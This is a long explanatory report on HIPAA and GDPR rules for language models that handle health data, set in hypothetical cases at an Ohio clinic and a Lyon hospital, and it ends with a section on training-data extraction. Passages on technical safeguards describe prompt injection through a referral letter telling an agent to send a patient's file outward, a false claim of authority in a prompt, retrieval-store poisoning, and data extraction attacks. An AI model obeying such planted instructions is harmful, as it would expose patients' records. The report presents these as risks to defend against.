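When a covered entity or business associate uses, discloses or requests PHI, it must make reasonable efforts to limit the information to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The exemption for treatment is narrower than people often suggest. The text that Bricker Graydon reproduces exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, and a provider's requests for information for treatment. The Ohio clinic can therefore send the whole discharge letter to the patient's new cardiologist. A model company is not a health care provider, so on the plain wording the clinic has to limit what it sends to the company, even though the summary will be used to treat the patient.

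A clinic could argue that the doctor who presses the button is a provider requesting information for treatment. That argument applies better to the summary the company sends back than to the letter the clinic sends out.

For routine disclosures, the clinic can adopt a standard protocol instead of judging each prompt separately. The protocol might have the summary tool send the letter without contact details, along with the current medicines list and the latest kidney results. Where HIPAA's minimum necessary standard applies, the clinic may not use or disclose an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it. A developer may find it simplest to send the whole chart, since current models accept very long prompts, but convenience would not be enough to justify doing so.

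Dhiman proposes a software layer between the record system and the model. It restricts each request to the records the task needs, replaces identifiers with codes where possible, checks the output for identifiers that should not be there, and keeps PHI out of the logs. This is design advice, and the paper does not measure how much PHI such a layer removes or how often it drops something the doctor needed. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* bases the standard on confidentiality practices already in common use. Unlike with referral letters, clinicians have few established habits for deciding what to put in a prompt. HHS published changes to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026, and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* lists their effective date as 19 January 2027.

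### Training a model on PHI

Whether a company may train a model on PHI depends largely on whose activity the training is. Health care operations are activities of the covered entity that relate to its functions as a provider, health plan or clearinghouse. The training mentioned in the definition of health care operations is the training of students, practitioners and other staff.

Suppose the Ohio clinic pays its vendor to fine-tune a model on 20,000 of its own discharge letters so that the summaries follow the clinic's format, and only the clinic uses the result. The clinic can reasonably call this quality improvement, which HIPAA treats as part of health care operations unless the primary purpose is to produce generalisable knowledge. If the clinic's doctors set up the project mainly to publish a finding about medical summaries, it would be research. They would then need the patients'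 authorisation, a waiver from a review board, or a limited data set, which omits names and other direct identifiers and requires a separate agreement with the recipient.

The dispute begins when the vendor adds the letters to the training data for a product it sells to everyone. A BAA may let a business associate use PHI for its own "proper management and administration", and the vendor can argue that improving its product is part of running its business. A BAA may also permit data aggregation, which means combining PHI from several covered entities. The vendor can also argue that the clinic that supplied the letters gets a better product.

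Data aggregation is the easier argument to test, because the definition requires the combined data to be used for analyses that relate to the health care operations of the covered entities involved. A vendor meets that condition if it pools letters from thirty clinics to show each one how its readmission rate compares with the others, but pooling the letters to build a product for another clinic mostly serves the vendor's own interests.

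"Management and administration" is vaguer. It plausibly covers an engineer who looks at a garbled summary to repair a fault. But if it covered everything that improves a vendor's product, it would leave little of the general rule that a business associate may not do with PHI what the clinic itself could not. A benefit to the clinic is weak evidence that training is part of the clinic's own operations, since customers benefit from almost anything a supplier learns. If, after the contract ends, the vendor still sells a model that the clinic's letters improved, the training is hard to describe as part of those operations.

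The duty to return or destroy PHI is another obstacle to training a model on it. A vendor can delete the letters from its files at the end of the contract, but it cannot easily remove what a model has memorised. If return or destruction is not feasible, the BAA must continue to protect the information and limit its use to the purposes that make return or destruction infeasible. A vendor could hardly keep selling a model that contained PHI under those limits.

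That leaves authorisation or de-identification for a general product. A valid authorisation must describe the information, name the recipient and the purpose, and give an expiry date or event. The clinic generally may not refuse treatment to a patient who declines to sign, and a patient who signs can later revoke the authorisation in writing, except to the extent that somebody has already relied on it. Collecting 20,000 signatures would be slow, so vendors have a strong reason to prefer de-identified data, which fall outside HIPAA. But creating de-identified data is itself a use of PHI, and a vendor may do it only if the BAA allows it.

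Federated learning lets clinics train a model together without pooling their records. Each clinic trains a copy on its own computers and sends only the parameter changes to a coordinator, which combines them. Dhiman warns that an attacker may be able to reconstruct some of the records from those changes, so the clinics should encrypt the changes or add noise to them.

A business associate may use PHI only as its BAA permits, so the vendor may not train on PHI if the BAA doesn't mention training. If the BAA lets the vendor use PHI to "provide and improve the services", the vendor can argue that this covers training. Even a clause that explicitly permits training does not allow it if the clinic could not lawfully use the PHI that way itself. The only two exceptions are for the vendor's own administration and for data aggregation. If the vendor gives the clinic a discount in exchange for the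 clinic's letters, the exchange may count as a sale of PHI, which requires an authorisation that mentions the payment.

Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026) suggests that BAAs should restrict the use of PHI to train or improve models without appropriate authorisation, define the permitted uses in more detail, and give covered entities a right to audit the vendor. Under § 164.504(e), which Bricker Graydon reproduces, a covered entity is itself in violation if it knows of a pattern of material breaches by its business associate and does not take reasonable steps to end them.

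### Required and addressable measures

The Security Rule applies to electronic PHI, which includes nearly all the PHI a model handles. Its text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Security and Privacy* (2021), consists of standards, many with more detailed implementation specifications. An organisation must implement any specification marked "required". If a specification is marked "addressable", the organisation must assess whether the measure is reasonable and appropriate in its situation, and adopt it if so. Otherwise it must record its reasons and adopt an equivalent measure, if one is reasonable. It may consider its size, its technical capabilities, the cost, and the likelihood and seriousness of the risks.

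An addressable measure is not optional, but it leaves some room for alternatives. If doctors in an emergency department share a computer, automatic log-off after two minutes may endanger patients. The department could instead use badges that lock the screen when the doctor walks away. Encryption is also addressable, but a clinic that sent unencrypted prompts over the internet would struggle to write a convincing justification, since encrypted connections are cheap and standard.

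These choices depend on the risk analysis, which is required. The organisation must accurately and thoroughly assess the risks to all the ePHI it holds, and then reduce them to a reasonable level. For the Ohio clinic, this means following the letter from the chart to the vendor, the model company and back, and asking at each point who could read it, change it or lose it. According to Dhiman, organisations easily overlook three kinds of store because they do not recognise them as ePHI: the indexes behind retrieval, the logs of prompts and answers, and the data sets that developers collect to test a model. The clinic must also re-evaluate its security when its operations change. If the vendor switches to another model company, the letters go to a different place, but the clinic's users may see no sign of the change.

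Paula Stannard, who directs HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR), told the April 2026 summit that the Security Rule applies to AI as it does to any other technology. Morgan Lewis reports that OCR named data leakage, data poisoning and the exposure of PHI without a BAA as key risks. OCR already pursues organisations that fail to complete a thorough risk analysis, and it also plans to pursue those without a detailed plan for managing the risks they find.

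### The five technical safeguards

Section 164.312 contains the rule's technical safeguards. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical safeguards* (2019) gives them as follows.

| Standard | Required specifications | Addressable specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Unique user identification; emergency access procedure | Automatic log-off; encryption and decryption |
| Audit controls | None beyond the standard itself | None |
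| Integrity | None beyond the standard itself | Mechanism to check that ePHI has not been altered or destroyed |
| Person or entity authentication | None beyond the standard itself | None |
| Transmission security | None beyond the standard itself | Integrity controls; encryption |

Access control means that only people and software programs with access rights can reach ePHI. Each user needs a unique name or number. A hosted model makes it harder to identify users because the clinic's software usually sends every request with the same API key, the password that identifies the clinic to the provider. The provider then can't tell which clinician made a request, so the clinic's own software has to record who did.

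A retrieval store can also undo the access limits of the original chart. If the clinic copies all its notes into one store, a receptionist's question about an appointment may return a passage from a psychiatric assessment, unless the software checks the receptionist's access rights before it searches. Many stores also hold an embedding of each passage, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Dhiman recommends securing these lists as ePHI, because an attacker may be able to recover text from them.

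Access control is hardest with software agents. Suppose the clinic gives a scheduling agent an account that can open all 80,000 charts because that is the easiest way to make it work. A receptionist who may see only the appointment book can then ask the agent about any patient. The agent may also read a referral letter containing a hidden instruction to send the patient's file to an outside address, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent obeys, an ordinary access check will not stop it, since the account is allowed to open the file. The clinic can reduce the damage by giving the agent only the requester's access rights, limited to the task and expiring after a few minutes. The short expiry works roughly like automatic log-off for a person. Doctors also need a way to open the original chart in an emergency when the model service is down.

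Audit controls record activity in systems that contain or use ePHI, and someone has to examine the records. A conventional record system logs that Dr Smith opened a patient's chart at 10.14. If Dr Smith asks a language model a question instead, the software might retrieve eleven passages from four documents, one of which may belong to the wrong patient. Dhiman observes that designers frequently leave prompts and retrieved passages out of their logs, although an investigator needs them to establish who saw what. But a log of the full text is another store of ePHI that someone could steal. Under zero data retention, the model provider has little to give an investigator, so the clinic must keep its own records. It could log the user, the patient, the time and the identifiers of the retrieved documents, and leave the text in the chart, where it is already protected.

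The integrity standard protects ePHI from improper alteration or destruction. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, can show that a stored letter is unchanged, but not that a summary of it is correct. If the model writes 50 mg where the letter has 5 mg, the clinic has a new, false record even though the letter is intact. This mistake is serious, but it probably does not violate the standard, because the rule defines integrity in terms of unauthorised changes. The doctor has to catch it when checking the draft. The standard applies more directly when an agent with permission to edit the chart overwrites the medicines list, or when an attacker plants false text in a retrieval store. A clinic can limit both risks by having agents propose changes for a person to approve, and by keeping earlier versions.

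Authentication means verifying that a person or entity seeking access is who they claim to be. Staff authenticate with passwords, badges and security codes. The clinic's software uses an API key, but anyone who steals the key can pose as the clinic until somebody cancels it. A model cannot reliably verify identity from text. If a prompt contains the sentence "I am the patient's surgeon, show me the psychiatric notes", the model can assess only whether the sentence is plausible. The system therefore has to establish the user's identity and access rights before the model receives the request, and nothing in a prompt should be able to expand those rights.

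Transmission security protects ePHI while it travels over a network. Hosted services can easily meet this duty by encrypting the connection between the clinic and the provider, but that protection ends when the provider decrypts the text for the model. Dhiman suggests running the model in a hardware enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the operator cannot read. The clinic's software checks the enclave's identity before sending anything, and the text stays encrypted outside the enclave. The clinic then has to trust the hardware manufacturer, and the provider would still be a business associate under HHS's reasoning about encrypted storage. If the clinic uses an agent, it also has to secure the connection to each outside system the agent contacts.

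### Breach notification

A breach is an acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule does not permit and that compromises the PHI's security or privacy. Under HIPAA, any acquisition, access, use or disclosure that the Rule does not permit is presumed to be a breach unless the organisation demonstrates a low probability that the PHI was compromised. Its assessment must consider at least four factors: the nature of the PHI and how easily it identifies someone, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

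Suppose a nurse at the Ohio clinic pastes a discharge letter into a personal chatbot account. HIPAA does not permit this disclosure because the clinic has no BAA with the chatbot company. The letter contains a name, a diagnosis and a note about drinking, and these details count heavily against the clinic. The company also has no HIPAA duties towards the patient. The clinic might ask the nurse to delete the conversation and the company to confirm that no copy remains. If the company doesn't answer, the clinic will have difficulty showing a low probability that the information was compromised, and it should notify the patient.

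HIPAA's definition of a breach has exceptions for some innocent mistakes. If a clinic's summary tool retrieves a passage from the wrong chart, and a doctor there notices it in the draft and deletes it, the clinic can probably rely on the exception for unintentional, good-faith access by its own staff. The exception would not apply if the passage reached another patient through the online portal.

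HIPAA requires breach notification only for unsecured PHI. HHS explains that a business associate need not notify its customer if a thief copies ePHI encrypted to the department's standard but does not get the key. This exception may cover a model company's encrypted prompt logs. The notification duty would apply if a stolen API key let the thief read the same logs in plain text.

A covered entity must notify patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering a breach. A business associate must notify the covered entity under the same time limit. If the Ohio clinic's vendor discovers on 2 March that strangers could read its logs, and tells the clinic on 20 March, the clinic's deadline is normally 19 May. If the vendor legally acts as the clinic's agent, the clinic is treated as having discovered the breach on 2 March, and the deadline is 1 May. Because the vendor's delay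 can use up the clinic's time, the clinic has good reason to set a much shorter reporting deadline in the BAA. By comparison, the GDPR would give the hospital in Lyon only 72 hours to notify its regulator.

The size of the breach determines when the clinic must notify HHS and whether it must also notify the local media. If the breach affects 1,200 people in Ohio, the clinic must notify HHS when it notifies the patients, and it must notify the local media because more than 500 residents of one state are affected. For a breach affecting 40 people, the clinic can report to HHS after the end of the year.

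### The proposed Security Rule of January 2025

HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule on 6 January 2025. HHS's *The Security Rule*, which the department reviewed in March 2026, lists it as a proposal, though vendors of compliance products often describe it as final. The latest final rule on that page dates from 2013. According to *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027* (Bourque, 2026), the proposal responded to a sharp rise between 2018 and 2023 in breaches affecting 500 or more people.

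The proposal would remove most of the distinction between required and addressable specifications. Organisations would have to encrypt ePHI in storage and in transit, with limited exceptions, and use multi-factor authentication. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* also lists network segmentation, annual penetration tests, and annual tests of incident response plans among the requirements. Business associates would have to verify their technical safeguards to their customers.

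Organisations would also have to keep an inventory of their technology and a map of how ePHI moves through it, and update both at least once a year. HHS explained that the inventory would include AI software that handles ePHI. It expected the risk analysis to consider how much ePHI an AI tool can access, who receives the data and who receives the output. The Ohio clinic would have to list the summary tool in its inventory and show the vendor and the model company on its map. The encryption requirement would cover the tool's retrieval store and prompt logs, but the model would still process readable text. Multi-factor authentication suits a doctor with a phone better than an agent that logs in at night with a stored key, so the clinic would need another way to secure the agent's account.

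HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal. In December 2025 over a hundred hospital systems and provider groups joined the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives in asking the department to withdraw it, objecting to its costs and its deadlines, which would give organisations 240 days from publication to comply with most of it. The objection has some force for a small practice that rents all its software and has no security staff, but less for the large companies that host models, which already routinely encrypt stored data and offer multi-factor authentication.

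The federal regulatory agenda had projected a final rule for May 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the agenda now projects July 2027, and HHS has moved the project from the "final rule stage" to "long term actions". The firm expects HHS to adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones that reduce risk the most. Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) also describes some form of final rule as likely. Stannard said in April that OCR would review the proposal and the comments in light of President Trump's cyber strategy, which calls for "common sense regulation".

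## How European regulators and courts have ruled on language models

German regulators have disagreed about whether a trained language model contains personal data, and the EU Court of Justice has not ruled on the question. If a model does contain personal data, the GDPR applies to the model file itself, no matter who stores it. People named in the training text could then request access to their data in the file or ask for it to be erased, and a hospital that downloaded the model would be storing their data. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR still covers the training, the prompts and the answers, but not the file.

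### The Hamburg commissioner's argument

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), makes the fullest case that language models store no personal data. The argument starts with how software splits text into pieces called tokens. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller lied") becomes pieces such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which is specific to Mia Müller. After "gel", a model might choose "ogen" to make "gelogen" (lied) or "b" to make "gelb" (yellow), depending on the context. Training teaches the model how the pieces relate, and the model stores those relationships as vectors, which are lists of numbers. The commissioner argues that the name itself appears nowhere in the model and concludes that training turns statements about individuals into general patterns of language.

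The commissioner contrasts these numbers with things the Court has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, each of which points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. In the commissioner's view, the fact that "ller" often follows "Mü" is information about German surnames, not about any particular Müller. The Danish regulator had reached a similar result in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report that gives conclusions without the underlying data.

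Researchers have made models output passages from their training text, including personal details. Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) replies that a plausible output may match a real person by chance, and that an attacker can check only by comparing it with the training set, which developers rarely publish in full. One research team put the cost of an attack at $200, but the commissioner objects that this covered 25 million queries and not the team's expertise or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Breaking through a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany. Under the case law of the EU Court of Justice, a person is identifiable only if someone can identify them by lawful means and without disproportionate effort, so the commissioner doubts that such attacks make the model's contents personal data.

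The token argument would also exempt an ordinary text file, which stores a name as a series of numbers, none of which concerns anyone on its own. The commissioner distinguishes a model from an encrypted file because a key restores the encrypted text in full, whereas no key restores a whole training set. That is true, but a woman whose phone number a chatbot reveals has the same complaint whether or not the rest of the training set can be extracted. The argument about effort is stronger, although its conclusion may vary from model to model and change as attacks improve. It also fits outsiders better than developers, who have the training set and can check the model's output against it.

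Other German regulators disagreed with Hamburg. In October 2024, Baden-Württemberg's regulator said that a person may be identifiable from numbers that encode data, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. Hamburg's commissioner may have changed his mind. Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, reports that the commissioner gave up the position in Hamburg's paper at a court hearing about Meta in May 2025. This account relies on two people who attended, one of them from the plaintiff's side, and the official minutes record only that he made a statement.

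### The EDPB's test

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and told authorities to assess them case by case. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant for every person in the training data. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Under a literal reading, a model that readily gives out one private person's address fails the test, even if it protects everyone else.

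The EDPB also addresses the argument about tokens and vectors, stating that information can relate to a person even when its technical encoding hides the connection. Models whose purpose is to supply personal data from their training set cannot count as anonymous. The Board's examples are a model fine-tuned to imitate one individual's voice and a model meant to answer questions about a particular person from its training data.

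For other models, the result depends on factors such as how unusual and precise the training records are, who can access the model, and how much time and money an attack would take. The EDPB expects more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can use, since outsiders may try methods the developer never thought of. A company with an internal model still has to consider leaks. Output filters make it harder to extract data through queries but do nothing against someone who has the parameters. The EDPB gives particular weight to privacy-preserving training techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the parameters. It also warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested.

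The developer has to document all this. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has ever extracted anything from the model.

| | Hamburg paper | EDPB test, if the model is not anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Storing a downloaded model | Not processing of personal data | Processing of personal data |
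| Access, correction and erasure | Apply to prompts and outputs | Can also apply to data in the model |
| Unlawful training by the developer | Does not affect the deployer | Can affect the deployer |

Under the Hamburg view, the woman who wrote about her hepatitis on a forum in 2014 can ask a chatbot's operator to correct or erase what appears about her in prompts and outputs. She has no claim about the parameters, so a filter that suppresses statements about her might be enough. If the model fails the EDPB's test, her request can extend to the model itself, and a filter would not remove her data from it.

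HmbBfDI states that storing a downloaded model on a hospital's server is not relevant under data protection law. The hospital still has to respect people's rights over prompts and outputs, take precautions against extraction, and have a legal basis if it fine-tunes the model on personal data. Under the EDPB's test, however, a hospital that stores a model containing personal data is probably a controller for those data and needs a legal basis for keeping them. If some of them concern health, it also needs an exception under Article 9. The exception for medical care, which covers the discharge letter in Lyon, fits poorly because the people in the training data are not the hospital's patients.

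Few hospitals could test for themselves whether personal data can be extracted from a model, but they can ask the developer for its documentation. The EDPB says this documentation should ideally include the results of attack tests and whatever the developer has told deployers about the remaining risks.

### Coded records after EDPS v SRB

The EU Court of Justice has ruled on the related question of whether data that one organisation can trace to a person are personal data for another organisation that cannot. The case began when the Spanish bank Banco Popular Español failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments, in pseudonymised form, to the consulting firm Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told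 them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed with them. The EU's General Court annulled his decision, and he appealed.

The Court of Justice ruled on 4 September 2025 that pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case, because the coding may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, press release, 2025). But the duty to inform people is part of the relationship between them and the controller that collected their data, so the SRB had to tell the commenters about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court also held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. It set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back.

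The case concerned Regulation 2018/1725, which governs how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. It defines personal data and pseudonymisation exactly as the GDPR does, so Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* predicts that the ruling will guide private companies too. Mondaq's *It's nothing personal* describes the ruling as a departure from the earlier assumption that pseudonymised data remain personal for everyone as long as someone has the key.

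If the Lyon hospital replaces the patient's name, date of birth and hospital number in the letter with a code and keeps the key, the model provider might be able to argue that the letter is not personal data in its hands. The provider would then need no legal basis of its own for handling the letter. The hospital's duties would not change, because it can still identify the patient. It would have to tell her that the provider receives her data, and it would need a legal basis and an Article 9 exception for sending the data and for any training it lets the provider do.

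A discharge letter is much harder to pseudonymise than a table. The text may still contain the phone number of the patient's daughter, and a rare diagnosis combined with an admission date may identify the patient to someone who knows the family. A large provider may also hold information from its other services that helps it identify people. One overlooked surname would make the letter personal data for the provider again. A hospital would be unwise to drop its processor contract because of this judgment.

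If the ruling applied to model files, the same model could be personal data for its developer and anonymous for a hospital that downloads it. It would be anonymous for the hospital only if the hospital had no reasonable means of getting personal data out of it. If anyone can get a person's address by typing their name into the model, the hospital can too, so the model would not be anonymous for the hospital.

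### Using a model that somebody trained unlawfully

The Hamburg paper and the EDPB also differ on what happens when a developer had no legal basis for training. HmbBfDI attributes the violation to the developer alone, so a company or public authority may go on using the model. For the EDPB, the answer depends on whether personal data remain in the model and on who uses it:

- If the developer uses the model itself and personal data remain in it, authorities assess the effect case by case. An order to delete the unlawfully processed data also prevents the developer from using them later. If the developer relies on legitimate interest for running the model, the unlawful training counts against it in the balancing test.
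- If another organisation deploys such a model, authorities examine both parties. The deployer has to show that it made an appropriate check of how the developer obtained the data, as the Lyon hospital would have to.
- If the developer has made the model anonymous, the unlawful training does not affect later use, though prompts that contain personal data still need their own legal basis.

A deployer cannot rely on an unsupported assurance that a model is anonymous, because the EDPB wants authorities to examine the claim. If the deployer relies on legitimate interest, technical limits can help, such as a filter that blocks personal data in the model's output and that the deployer cannot remove. The developer may have to tell its customers when it erases personal data, because Article 19 of the GDPR requires controllers to notify recipients of erasures. National law can be stricter, as in Italy,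 where the data protection code forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

An authority can consider the cost and feasibility of retraining when it decides whether to order a model's deletion. This gives a hospital some protection against suddenly losing a tool, but does not guarantee that it can keep it. The hospital also has little precedent to rely on, because a court overturned a regulator's finding that OpenAI had trained its models without an adequate legal basis.

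### Italy and OpenAI

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT went offline there. The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered changes, including an information campaign in the Italian media, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*. ChatGPT became available in Italy again soon afterwards.

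The Garante did not adopt its decision on a fine until 2 November 2024, and announced it in December. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the March breach, had started training without identifying a legal basis for it, had told people too little in its privacy policy, had no system to check users' ages, and had not carried out the campaign. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

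On 18 March 2026 the Rome court annulled the Garante's whole decision, ruling only on which regulator was entitled to act. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that processes data across borders answers to the regulator of the member state where it has its main or only EU establishment, which acts as lead authority. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so every national regulator could act. The Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings and almost nine months before the Garante decided on the fine.

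The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by February 2024, and it had sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The judge in Tribunale di Roma (2026) disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which pending proceedings move to the new lead authority unless the first regulator has already adopted a final decision. The opinion says its questions "mainly" concern continuing violations, and she took "mainly" to mean that the rule also covers finished ones. She added that a court would otherwise have to examine the violations in detail just to determine who could investigate them. The judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and did not examine the others, so nobody has ruled on appeal whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training.

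*Establish, Then Escape*, an article on AI-Regulation.com and the European Law Blog, finds this reasoning unpersuasive. It doubts that Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there, because a lead authority's powers come from that establishment. If neither Italy nor Ireland can act, nobody can punish what a company did at launch. The 2019 opinion does provide for the proceedings to continue in the new country, so the gap may be smaller than the article suggests. But the Irish regulator would have to accept the case, and a court would have to uphold its powers.

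The judge left room for emergency measures under Article 66, which lets a national regulator take provisional steps when people's rights need urgent protection. A regulator can therefore still stop a new service quickly, as the Garante did in 2023, even if another authority would be responsible for any later fine. The Garante's website lists the text of its decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), as "temporarily removed" because of the judgment.

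### Meta and X

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is also the lead authority for Meta and X, and it obtained changes from both without a ruling on whether the training was lawful. Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it wanted to train its Llama models on European users' content, but postponed the plan in June after the DPC and others objected. The DPC then asked the EDPB for an opinion, which became Opinion 28/2024. Meta submitted a revised plan, and after further recommendations from the DPC it improved the form that lets users object and removed some identifying details from the training data. The DPC did not prohibit the training, but told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well these measures worked.

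A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's training, but the court refused on 23 May 2025 (case 15 UKl 2/25). According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the court found that Meta did not need consent because it had a legitimate purpose and could not achieve it as effectively in a less intrusive way. The court also reasoned that training required large amounts of data that nobody could reliably anonymise in full, and that users had known about the plan since 2024 and could object. Meta began training four days after the ruling.

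The court found no violation by Meta, but it made only a summary assessment in urgent proceedings. The judgment is final in those proceedings, though the parties can still bring a main action. The law firm Freshfields (2025) calls the ruling convincing and reads it as confirming that Meta's approach complies with the GDPR, which is more than the court decided.

Pesch is much more critical. She objects that the judges relied on informal statements from a Meta manager in California and on a one-page press release that the DPC had issued the night before the hearing and that cited no article of the GDPR. Her two witnesses say the judges had leaned the other way during the hearing, which is hard to check from three pages of minutes. But a press release without legal reasoning is weak support for a finding of lawfulness. Hamburg's commissioner told the hearing that he would start urgent proceedings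 against Meta in Germany, and dropped the plan after the judgment to keep the European position consistent. A Dutch foundation then applied to the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein, which dismissed the application in August 2025 because the matter was no longer urgent.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) took X to the country's High Court for using Europeans' data to train its chatbot Grok. X used the data from 7 May to 1 August 2024, according to The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X*, and on 8 August it promised to stop. Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts* reports that X made the promise permanent the following month and the DPC ended the case. The court therefore never decided whether the training had been lawful. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into that question, covering public posts by users in the EU and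 the wider European Economic Area. It announced a second inquiry on 17 February 2026, into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users apparently made with Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

### DeepSeek and Character.AI

The two companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek have no EU establishment, so each national regulator can act against them, as each could against OpenAI in 2023. In early 2025 the Garante restricted the companies' processing of Italian users' data, after the app had reached millions of downloads within days, according to Garante Privacy (2026). *Establish, Then Escape* counts about a dozen European authorities investigating DeepSeek in parallel. By the Rome court's logic, the companies could end all these proceedings by opening an office in one member state and having it recognised before any authority reaches a decision.

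The Italian measure concerns what the companies do with their users' data. DeepSeek also publishes its models' parameters, so a hospital can run a model on its own servers without sending the companies anything. As before, whether the hospital is storing personal data about strangers depends on whether the Hamburg view or the EDPB's test applies.

Italy has continued to impose fines since the Rome judgment. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the companion chatbot Character.AI, €158,000. The news agency Radiocor reported that the fine covered gaps in the company's privacy notice, weak protection of minors, and delays in carrying out an impact assessment and appointing an EU representative. The GDPR requires a representative only from companies without an EU establishment, so the Garante presumably had no lead authority to defer to.

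### The weight of these decisions, especially for health data

EDPS v SRB carries the most authority, because national courts must follow the Court of Justice's interpretation of EU law. The Cologne and Rome judgments bind only the parties, though other courts may find their reasoning useful. The Hamburg paper was meant to stimulate debate and is not binding. National regulators must take the utmost account of the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024. Such opinions can also carry weight in court, and the Garante's €15 million fine was overturned largely because of an earlier EDPB opinion.

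In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB mentions Article 9's prohibition on processing special category data and the Court of Justice's judgment on mixed datasets, but does not analyse the article. It leaves open whether a developer that finds a few thousand diagnoses in a web corpus can rely on the leeway the Court gave search engines, as the Cologne court thought Meta could.

The Cologne case covered only part of Meta's training plans. Meta had announced that it would train on public posts and on adult users' conversations with its AI, but the consumer organisation asked the court to rule only on content that users had published on Facebook and Instagram. People are more likely to describe their symptoms to a chatbot than in a public post, and the judgment does not cover those conversations. Taylor Wessing's *OLG Köln zu Training von Meta-KI-Modellen mit Nutzerdaten* (2025) finds guidance in the judgment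 for every company that wants to train on customer data. However, the judgment is even less help to a hospital, because patients do not publish their hospital records and the court gave weight to Meta's users having long known about the plan.

None of these cases concerned a model trained on patient records. If the Lyon hospital fine-tuned a model on its discharge letters, several of the EDPB's factors would count against calling the model anonymous, since the letters are detailed and many describe unusual combinations of illness and treatment. The hospital would do best to treat the model as health data, restricting access and not publishing the parameters, until it can show otherwise with its own tests and documents.

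The Digital Omnibus may settle part of the question before the Court does, if its exception for leftover sensitive data in AI datasets becomes law. *Gutachten „KI-Rechtsgrundlage“*, an expert opinion for Germany's federation of consumer organisations (Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband), recommends replacing the Commission's version of that exception with a separate article on AI training. The exception would not help a hospital that deliberately trains a model on its patients' letters.

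## Experiments on whether models reveal their training data

The dispute between Hamburg's commissioner and the EDPB depends partly on how much training text people can extract from a model and what they need to know to do it, both of which researchers can test. Extraction means recovering memorised text from a model by querying it or examining its parameters.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to tell whether it was in the training set. This reveals less than extraction but can still do harm. A 2026 review by Tonekaboni and colleagues gives the example of a researcher who has a tissue slide from a known patient, finds signs that it was in the training data of a breast cancer model, and so learns that the patient had cancer or was tested for it. Researchers often report the success of these attacks as an AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a record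 from the training set above one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, give a formal definition of extractable text. Take a model f and a piece of text s. The text counts as extractable with k tokens of context if some other text p, k tokens long, meets two conditions:

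- p followed directly by s occurs in the training data of f, and
- f produces s when it receives p as its prompt and always chooses the most likely next token.

If a training letter contains "Her daughter's number is 555-6789" and the model completes "Her daughter's number is" with that number, the number is extractable with four words of context. This definition of extractability counts only exact copies, so it misses cases where a model reveals a diagnosis from its training data in different words.

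### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

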